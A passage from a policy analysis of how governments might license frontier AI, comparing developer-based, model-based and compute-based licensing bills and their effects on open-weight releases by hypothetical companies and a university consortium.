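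Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that developers often test for misuse without specifying the attacker. A model that is safe in the hands of a novice with a weekend might be dangerous in the hands of a funded group with two years. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run the tests, much as medical researchers register a trial plan in advance. OpenAI's study specified some of these. A licensing authority could set the attacker profile itself, which would make applications comparable and stop applicants from choosing a convenient one. Uncertainty would remain because, as Zhang notes, tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

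### Staged and tiered release

Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, since they cannot undo publication. Thinking Machines proposes that trusted defenders first use a powerful model through a hosted service so they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders might then fine-tune it on the company's servers, vetted safety researchers might study its internal workings, and the public might use it under monitoring. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so, which it might not for some models.

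Staged release fits licensing well because every condition in the table above, including suspension, is still available while the model stays on the company's servers. A regulator could license each stage separately, and a permit to sell access would not allow the company to publish the weights.

The proposal does not yet contain the rules such a regulator would need. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. Monitored access can also miss a serious attacker who expects the weights to be published in three months and simply waits. Inkling does not show how well the stages work, because Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were already available at launch, alongside hosted fine-tuning. The company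 could fairly answer that Inkling was not a frontier model and did not need to go through every stage. It also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in a stage that it describes as capturing most of the benefits of openness.

Özcan and colleagues propose sorting models into tiers by how safe their developers can show them to be. Most systems could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, an arrangement based on medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' shorter account, *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, suggests that some models might need verified downloads in the future.

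A regulator can still change or end access to a model in a sandbox, but after a verified download, one careless or dishonest person with the file can make it public. Özcan and colleagues address this partly with security standards for approved users, which universities would have to pay for, and they acknowledge that the access systems need continuing money and staff. They also note that the institutes have quite different priorities. Most importantly, they concede that some future models may fit no safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. On their reasoning, that might be the right result, but a regulator that adopted their plan should not present it as a guarantee that open release will always be possible.

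Toh and Jain go further and would rule out public weights at the frontier. Models in their lowest tier, for education, could be fully open. The middle tier, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. In the top tier, only vetted organisations would have access, through hosted services or similar arrangements, and the weights would not be publicly downloadable. Independent bodies such as AI safety institutes, rather than developers, would assign the tiers.

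Each model gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field of use (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model that scores 2, 3, 1 and 2 is therefore in the top tier because of its autonomy alone. Taking the maximum is cautious, since good results on three measures cannot offset a bad one on the fourth. But it also produces odd results. Toh and Jain place any system offered for operational use in aviation in the top tier, so a small model that helped mechanics look up part numbers could not have public weights, while an identical model offered to students could.

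They also argue that permitted access should fall as capability, autonomy and potential harm rise, and express this as a mathematical limit. They give no way to calculate the limit, and the curves in their diagrams are only illustrative. They admit that weights leak, that some developers abroad will publish anyway, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power. To limit that concentration, they propose a broad middle tier and structured access for outside researchers and auditors.

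The argument about derivatives also creates a problem for the lower tiers. If evaluating a model reveals little about modified versions of it, a model in the education tier can move up after publication. For example, someone could connect it to tools and let it act for hours without supervision, which would raise its autonomy score above the one the regulator approved. Toh and Jain accept this because a weak model can do only limited damage, even without safeguards. That is probably right for small models, but near the boundary between tiers the regulator would need to test the most autonomous system that someone could build from the weights.

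## What happens when the developer is licensed?

Sorting models into tiers requires judging each one, and that judgement can go out of date as soon as someone changes the weights. Entity-based rules avoid this by covering how a developer runs its AI work as a whole.

### The case for regulating organisations

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) begin by arguing that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Models trained to reason this way also do better when they get more computing power to work on a question, which a training-compute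 threshold doesn't measure.

Training compute is hard to define. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run that failed, or try a technique that doesn't help, and the law has to specify which of this compute counts. If states define it differently, the same model could be regulated in one state but not another.

Their second premise is that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish its own safety procedures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but knows unpublished details about biological weapons. A rule about the properties of each model would not cover these dangers.

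Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to a law that names the dangerous capabilities themselves. They argue that experts still disagree about which capabilities matter and how to measure them, and that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought it under regulation.

Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small agency concentrate on a few firms. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capability in the systems it was training,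 storing or deploying. The law would then not need to define a "new" model, which the FRONTIER Act's term "substantial modification" does poorly.

One argument for licensing AI developers is that they resemble banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of anything the manufacturer does next. The comparison with banks works well for a model on the developer's own servers. A published model is more like the drug, because nothing the developer does after publication changes the copies that people already have. The argument is therefore a good reason to supervise the developer's laboratory, its security and its decision to publish, but a much weaker reason to expect that supervision to control the model afterwards.

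Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending between several companies to stay below the threshold. They answer that American courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well below any sensible spending threshold. They accept that entity-based rules might then be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading firms. On how to regulate everyone else, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". This matters a great deal for open weights, because publishing a model is one of the main ways its capabilities spread.

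### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such combinations could be a sensible intermediate step. A developer comes under the bill by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its duties then increase in tiers according to its size. The bill measures size by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates (companies under the same control). Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

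| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report risks from internal use |
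| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

In a statement that Capitol Releases republished, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is a fair description of the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no minimum size, so Consortium B would fall into it because its model used 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

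A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its pay must not depend on the result. A very large developer's verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, by asking whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

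The verifier cannot stop a release. The company has 14 days to say how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill penalises a company that fails to respond, but apparently not one that responds on time and rejects the advice. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order.

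Company A is in the large tier, so it needs an auditor but no verifier. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to hire verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but in July the sponsors limited that duty to the very large tier. The draft would also have protected employees who report wrongdoing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has no such protections. The omission is surprising because the bill regulates companies partly by their internal conduct, and employees are often the first to see a company break its own rules.

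### One company, several sizes

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It has no spending test. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits beginning in 2028, and a revenue threshold at California's level would exempt any developer that California treats as small. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", also set the threshold for its heaviest duties at $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

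According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

These differences matter most for a fourth kind of developer, a new laboratory with wealthy investors that gives its models away. Suppose Company D has spent $3.6 billion on AI research over three years, or $1.2 billion a year, and earned $30 million in total. It trained its model with 2×10^26 FLOP and published the weights.

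| Test for the heavier duties | Company A | Consortium B | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Company A is large under the FRONTIER Act because it earned $300 million and spent $2 billion over three years. It is small in California because it earned about $100 million each year. The other two tests use annual spending, which averaged $667 million for A. If A had spent the same total as $300 million, $500 million and then $1.2 billion, both tests would cover it in the third year.

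D spends more than A and has also published a frontier model, but it falls outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier because it has earned less than $50 million. Requiring both revenue and spending is a serious weakness of the test. Companies that publish their models tend to earn less from them than companies that sell access, so the revenue requirement is likely to exclude the developers whose releases are hardest to reverse. Anthropic's test, which requires either revenue or spending, would avoid this.

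Consortium B meets none of the four tests because it has no revenue and trains on a public supercomputer. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts that a developer has paid or incurred, so free computing time would add little or nothing to B's total. If a single university ran the project, it might be a large developer in California, which counts gross revenue from any source. A large research university can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, hospitals and grants. But the FRONTIER Act's spending test would almost certainly keep the university out of the upper tiers.

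None of the reported changes in Representative Trahan's November revision alters the size tests, but the differences between those tests may matter more because the revision would leave stricter state laws in place. Her office had described the July clause on state law as aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Under that clause, a company outside the federal upper tiers would probably have escaped the state's version of the same duties too.

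The revision could change that. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $500 million on AI in three years would count as large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act, so the state duty might survive and still apply. But a state law can cover more companies while imposing lighter requirements on each, and it is unclear whether such a law would count as stricter.

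### Small models, small labs and spin-offs

Under a purely entity-based law, a large company's duties could extend to everything it makes. The regular disclosures Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would cover any system the company was storing or deploying, including a small open model meant to run on a laptop. This would usually add little work, since the company could include the model in a report it already had to write. But if the law required a separate assessment for every release, the company might stop publishing its small models, while a start-up could publish an identical one without an assessment.

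The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. A large developer's framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and a model below 10^26 FLOP does not count as one. The developer could therefore publish a model trained with 10^24 FLOP without a transparency report.

The opposite problem, a small lab with a powerful model, is more serious. If an efficient lab trains a dangerous model with 8×10^25 FLOP, the bill does not apply. If the lab exceeds 10^26 FLOP but is not a large developer, as with Company D, it must publish a transparency report with each release. The report must include risk assessments, but only those "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", and only large developers need a framework. D could apparently comply by listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, without testing whether the model helps people build weapons.

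The bill's heavier duties can also take effect after the weights are public. Suppose D publishes its weights when its three-year revenue is $30 million. The model becomes popular, customers pay D for support, and within a year revenue passes $50 million. D now counts as large and has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but its weights are already public. The delay would matter less for a hosted model, because the company could still change the safeguards. A law aimed at open releases could count planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text does, or apply the heavier duties before a developer first publishes frontier weights.

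The affiliate rule addresses the simplest form of evasion, but the July text defines affiliates too narrowly if read literally. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a controller that way. This leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well read the definition more broadly given its obvious purpose, but Congress could easily add "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

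A very large company that spins off a laboratory to publish open models is harder to deal with. If the company kept control and the affiliate rule worked as intended, the laboratory would be very large from its first frontier model. If the company gave up control but remained the laboratory's main investor and supplier of computing power, only the laboratory's own money would count. Courts can disregard a sham company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, but not a genuinely independent laboratory. Regulators could count money from major investors, but this would also catch many ordinary start-ups with a wealthy backer. Emergency orders are harder to avoid because they would also bind a developer's affiliates and successors.

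A foreign developer that spent as much on AI as A could end up in a lower tier. The bill covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. A foreign laboratory that offered its model to Americans would probably be a frontier developer. But the bill counts AI spending only if the developer paid or incurred it in interstate or foreign commerce, so what the laboratory paid its own staff and local suppliers might not count.

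### What a licence would add

None of these laws or bills requires the developer to hold a licence. The FRONTIER Act licenses only verifiers, and the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be adequately safe. A verifier can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to make it. This could make verifiers cautious about open weights. People can find new ways to misuse a published model years after the assessment, when the developer can no longer fix the copies, so it may be safest for a verifier to advise against publishing.

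The registration duty looks more like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The company must list its names, offices, main owners and contacts in the statement and renew it every year. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, officials cannot refuse a complete statement, however dangerous the model. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about half a percent of A's annual AI spending.

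Under a true developer licence, a developer could not operate until it had shown officials that it had adequate security, testing and management. Representative Jayapal's proposal for federal charters is the nearest American example. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe nuclear regulation, with its operating licences, constant inspections and staff clearances, as the strictest form that entity-based rules could take, but they do not recommend it.

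Licensing the developer would mainly add control over an open-weight publisher's next model. If A published weights that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, the regulator could revoke its licence to stop it from training or releasing a successor. A company that hoped to stay in business for decades would take this threat seriously, but Consortium B might disband after training one model and so have little to lose. A start-up's founders could also close the company and start a new one, unless the regulator checked their records as well as the firm's.

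Revoking a developer's licence might also prevent it from developing or releasing a corrected version of a model it had already published, even though the old copies would still be in use. A sensible licensing law would let the developer keep issuing safety fixes under supervision.

The larger difficulty is that a licensed organisation normally does not need permission for each decision. A bank can reverse many of its mistakes, and its supervisor can order changes while it keeps operating, but nobody can recall published weights. If a licensed company could publish any model it judged safe, the regulator might learn of a mistake only after thousands of people had downloaded the file. The licence could require separate approval before each release of frontier weights, but the regulator would then have to assess individual models, which entity-based regulation was supposed to make less important.

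## What happens when each model is licensed?

A regulator that assesses individual models needs a procedure for doing it. S.5616, the Senate bill that lapsed in January 2025, set one out in detail. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary with national security experience. Under the U.S. Senate text, Company A's release would have gone through these steps:

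1. The office designs a test of how much a model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It may not require tests for any other risk.
2. A runs the test on its own model, then sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The Under Secretary decides whether to review the model. A review must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Officials score A's results against a standard rubric, judge whether A has done enough to stop the model producing dangerous outputs, and can demand more material.
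4. If the review finds too great a risk to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, but must tell A within five days of the review ending and explain why.
5. A can submit new material and request another review, which the office must prioritise and finish within 90 days.
6. A can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

If every stage took the full time and A lost both reviews before appealing, the process would last about 280 days. The bill does not provide for an appeal to a court.

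This procedure falls slightly short of a licence. The review is optional, and the ban applies only to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. As written, the text would therefore let A publish the day after sending its notice, before officials had finished their work. The office had a year to write regulations and could probably have closed this gap. If it didn't, a prohibition on day 90 would shut down a hosted service but would come too late to withdraw weights that A had already published.

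The office also could not reopen its review of a model on its own initiative, because it could start a review only when a developer sent a notice or requested a second review. If officials learned six months after release that A's model was dangerous, the bill would give them no power over that version, whether A hosted it or had published its weights.

The bill handles marginal risk better than most developers do. It defines baseline risk as what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Earlier frontier releases therefore do not raise the baseline, and small increases in risk cannot add up unnoticed. The baseline could still rise gradually as models trained below 10^26 FLOP, which are not covered, keep improving.

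The rubric is less suitable for open weights because it measures whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs, and users can remove the safeguards from a published model. Officials could design the test to assess the model without its safeguards, since the bill lets them examine the weights and the types of training data, but the bill doesn't require this. A might therefore pass because of protections that would last a few hours after release.

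The bill covers general-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP, as well as specialised models of that size designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear subjects or hacking. It has no exemption for universities or nonprofits. Consortium B would have to follow the same steps as A, even if B had trained a biology model purely for research.

### The bills of late 2026

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, and Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the central role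 to the National Security Agency (NSA).

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a model licence. Schiff announced it on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate it. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argued that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves because any that slows down for safety risks falling behind. That argument applies better to A than to B, because B has no customers to lose.

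The SAFE AI Act was an outline in November and is now a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Developers would be liable for some unintended harm their models did to other people. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect after 18 months.

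In a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy describes a check before systems "go into wide use", which is much narrower than testing before internal use. If university B trained a model and let only its own students study it, a rule about wide use would probably not apply, but a rule about internal use might.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, has the shortest timetable. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. Gottheimer prefers government reviewers because he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity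 and security clearances to replace them.

The proposals differ in who tests the model and in what happens if officials fail to act:

| Proposal | Who tests | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (lapsed) | The developer | The developer may deploy |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The developer may deploy after the deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer may not release the model |
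| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model probably has to wait, since testing comes first |

The right-hand column is especially important for open weights. If the NSA misses its deadline on a hosted model, the company can launch, and officials can still raise a problem later. If the model is open, the same missed deadline allows an irreversible release that no one has judged safe. The MONITOR Act avoids that risk, but an understaffed regulator could hold up a model indefinitely unless the law limited the wait. A law could approve hosted models automatically if the deadline passes, but require a decision on open weights within a fixed time.

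Neither Hashim and colleagues nor MeriTalk reports how the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft or the American AI Security Act would determine which models are covered, or any wording on open weights, universities or nonprofits. If the bills set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they would cover the models of both A and B unless a separate size test or exemption applies. Whether Nonprofit C needs approval would depend on how the bills treat fine-tuning. Publishing weights would need approval under any definition of release as broad as the one in S.5616.

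Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) mentions a Senate bill from Mark Warner that would establish testing before deployment. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so a developer might need state approval as well as federal approval. The MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

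### Approval at the government's request

The United States has already delayed one model's release and removed others from public use without any of these bills. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary scheme and disclaimer about licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw both from public use. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, treats this as the point when the programme stopped being voluntary in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

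The disclaimer did not prevent the export controls because it begins "Nothing in this section" and therefore limits only what officials can do under that part of the order. Export controls rest on separate law. They are also a licensing system, because a company needs the government's permission to export whatever they cover. Anthropic probably withdrew the models completely because a public chatbot has users in many countries.

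OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release. The delay lasted 12 days, compared with the 90 days in S.5616.

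In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process and the meaning of "frontier model" were still uncertain, as was whether companies could really refuse review. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The September accord already included external auditors, though AP describes its measures as largely voluntary.

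"De facto licensing" reasonably describes the pressure on companies but overstates the law. OpenAI would not have broken any licensing law by launching GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it depends on the government as a customer. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one, because the administration influences the standards, early access and the release date. Hashim and colleagues support stronger regulation but reach a similar view, describing the MONITOR Act as in effect making the current approach formal.

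The Center's main concern is that officials could abuse secret rules. In theory, they could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other, or delay a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants any power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, to come with public disclosure and access to the courts.

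Informal approval works poorly for open-weight developers, because officials have to make their request before the weights are public and so must know that a release is coming. An August exemption for American open models may now spare A that request. Even without the exemption, B would have had a harder time than A, because a university project has no Washington office and cannot consult a framework that the government has not published. The government can also put pressure on B through the public money and public supercomputer that B relies on.

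The definition of a frontier model can also favour open weights. The Center describes covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Suppose officials delay a closed model in April because of its hacking ability, and an open model reaches the same level in July. If closed models have improved since April, the open model may no longer count as frontier, though it is as capable as the one officials delayed and much harder to withdraw. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it stays fixed until someone changes it.

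### Why a single decision weighs more on open weights

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $100 million of damage a month, and officials would discover this two months after release. If A hosted the model, A could shut it down then, and the damage would come to $200 million. If A had published its weights and people kept using it for two years, the damage would be $2.4 billion. A regulator willing to accept an expected loss of $12 million would therefore accept a 6% chance that the hosted model was dangerous, but only a 0.5% chance for the open one.

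The figures are invented. The same reasoning applies to benefits, because a hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if A goes bankrupt or raises its prices. The public therefore loses more when a regulator refuses to license an open model. But a regulator is likely to attract more blame for a disaster than for blocking a useful model, so it would probably be stricter with open weights than the balance of harms and benefits justified.

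Licensing the hosted service and the weights separately would make this easier, but S.5616 does not let the Under Secretary approve one and refuse the other. If A sent one notice covering both, the Under Secretary would have to allow both or prohibit both, even if only the weights seemed dangerous. A could avoid this by launching its service under one notice and publishing the weights under a later one. Read literally, the bill would require the later notice, because publishing the weights would be a further act of deployment.

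The bill also counts private access as deployment, which complicates safety work. A would have to test the model and notify the office before letting trusted security researchers use it for three months ahead of publication. The executive order's voluntary scheme, by contrast, lets trusted partners test a model before its public release.

### New versions and modified copies

A model-based licence also has to specify when a changed model needs new permission. The American AI Security Act requires it after "substantial modifications". S.5616 has no rule for updates, so a developer would have to guess whether a new version was a new model.

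Licensing each model can be a heavier burden for closed developers than for open ones. A company with a hosted service might adjust its model every week, and a strict rule could require dozens of reviews a year. An open-weight developer might publish only two versions a year and need two reviews.

Open developers face a different problem when review delays a safety correction. Suppose A discovers that its published model will give detailed help with a pathogen, and trains a corrected version. If the correction counts as substantial, the NSA could take up to 60 days to review it, leaving users with only the faulty version. A company with a hosted model could switch it off while it waited. A sensible law would let developers publish safety corrections immediately, with review afterwards. S.5616 gives priority only to developers who have already received a prohibition.

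C could need more approvals than A, because S.5616 would treat C as a developer. If C released a new version every month and the office reviewed each for 90 days, three versions would be under review at any time.

Officials would not have the capacity to review every modified model. S.5616 authorises $50 million for the office and lets it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, in addition to its regular staff and people on loan from other agencies. If people published 1,000 modified versions of A's model in a year, and each review took one official two weeks, the reviews alone would occupy about 40 officials. The office could ignore most notices, because reviews are optional, but then the 1,000 modifiers would have run government tests for little purpose. A strict licence would be worse, because the backlog would prevent publication.

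This problem would be small if officials reviewed only the original frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to make government purchases depend on an assessment by CAISI. The Institute notes that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases, but it counts only about five frontier laboratories and thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That estimate no longer holds if everyone who modifies an open model also needs a review.

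Even a generous budget would not cover every change because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note in their Carnegie Endowment paper, powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A user could connect A's approved model to C's approved model and a set of hacking tools without training anything, so officials would have no new model to review. A company that hosts its own model can at least see some of these combinations in its customers' requests.

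### Waiting without revenue

A earns about $100 million a year, so a 90-day waiting period would cost it at most about $25 million in sales, and less if customers kept paying for an older model. Closed competitors would have to wait just as long, so the delay would not widen the gap between open and closed models in the United States. A would mainly lose ground to foreign developers who did not need American approval.

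B has no sales to lose during a review, but it also has no income to keep the project going. Suppose B has two years of funding and finishes training in month 21. A 90-day review would use up the remaining three months. If officials prohibited the model at the end of the review, B could request another review, but by then the grant would have ended and some researchers would have left for other jobs. There might be nobody left to run new tests or answer the office's requests. A could hire people to deal with the objections, so the same prohibition might delay A but end B's project.

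B could reduce the damage by publishing its paper, code and data during the review, since S.5616 covers the release of models. It could also ask funders in advance to pay for an extra six months. But other scientists could not check the results against the model, and few could afford to train it again.

Even sharing the model within the consortium might need approval. If the lead university alone is the developer, sending the weights to a partner university counts as deployment, but if the whole consortium is the developer, the partners can share them freely. The consortium's legal agreement might therefore determine whether its own researchers have to wait for government approval.

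The NSA's shorter review would fit B's timetable better, but if some of the agency's concerns were classified, B's researchers might receive recommendations without the reasons for them. They would then have to carry out the recommendations without fully understanding them, or abandon the release. A company can employ cleared staff to deal with the agency, but many university projects include foreign students who could not get a clearance.

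A licensing law could set a shorter deadline for noncommercial developers and keep their applications open if their funding ran out. Neither change would make a dangerous university model safer to publish, so officials would still need to test B's model as thoroughly as A's. But they could run more of B's tests themselves, because B can least afford to run them and, unlike A, would gain no commercial advantage from the help.

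## What happens when computing power is licensed?

A review before release comes after the developer has paid to train the model. If the law instead licensed training runs above a set size, anyone planning one, including Company A and Consortium B, would need permission before starting, even if they never meant to release the model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how lighter duties could develop into such a licence. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Eventually regulators would have to approve each run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. Data centres would also send usage reports to auditors, who could look for secret runs by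 sending a cryptographic challenge to random chips, since a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run. Developers who refused oversight could not collect enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends compute as a trigger because it generally corresponds to performance, though performance sometimes leaps unexpectedly. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the measure's popularity to export officials already knowing how to write numerical thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure. Both can be true, and a convenient measure is still useful as long as it tracks the danger.

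### Registration, licences and bans

The U.S. Senate bill S.5616 requires the owner of a data centre that can perform 10^20 operations per second to report the centre's location and the owner's name. It does not require permission to build the centre or to train a model there. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 100,000 of them. A centre half that size could finish B's run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP in 35 days at peak speed, or in about 104 days at a more realistic third of peak, without its owner having to report the centre.

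The bill would require cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to record a foreign customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and to report transactions that might threaten national security. Because the bill treats anyone in the United States as a "United States person", a foreign student in Ohio could rent chips without a check, but a university in Toronto could not.

The bill also calls for safety testing standards that apply during training. But it covers a model only if users in the United States can access it, so on a literal reading the standards might not apply while a model is still in training.

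Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) went much further in *Defense in Depth*, proposing a new agency with power to license both development and deployment. Their company, Gladstone AI, wrote the plan for the State Department, which did not adopt its views. Under their illustrative scheme, anyone starting from scratch would need at least 18 months to train a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

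Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* gives the tiers from the full plan, with the second starting at 10^23 FLOP, the third at 10^24 and the fourth at 10^25. The plan treats models in the fourth tier as too dangerous to develop yet. A and B would be in that tier, as would GPT-4, which Mowshowitz puts at about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Training GPT-4 over 18 months would take 4.4×10^17 operations per second, or about 450 H100s at peak speed. S.5616's reporting threshold is more than 200 times that rate. A reply to the essay from the report's side says that all the numbers are examples, because any specific threshold could soon be out of date.

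*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. In a brief for governments, ControlAI proposes national regulators that would license developers above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". Using both tests is sensible because an efficient laboratory might stay below the compute threshold and still meet the benchmark. A third proposal, Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, would begin with the US government asking companies to stop new runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. A and B would both be below that limit.

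| Proposal | Compute trigger | Permission to train? | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 | Data centres at 10^20 operations per second; models above 10^26 FLOP | No | Needs a notice, and officials may prohibit it |
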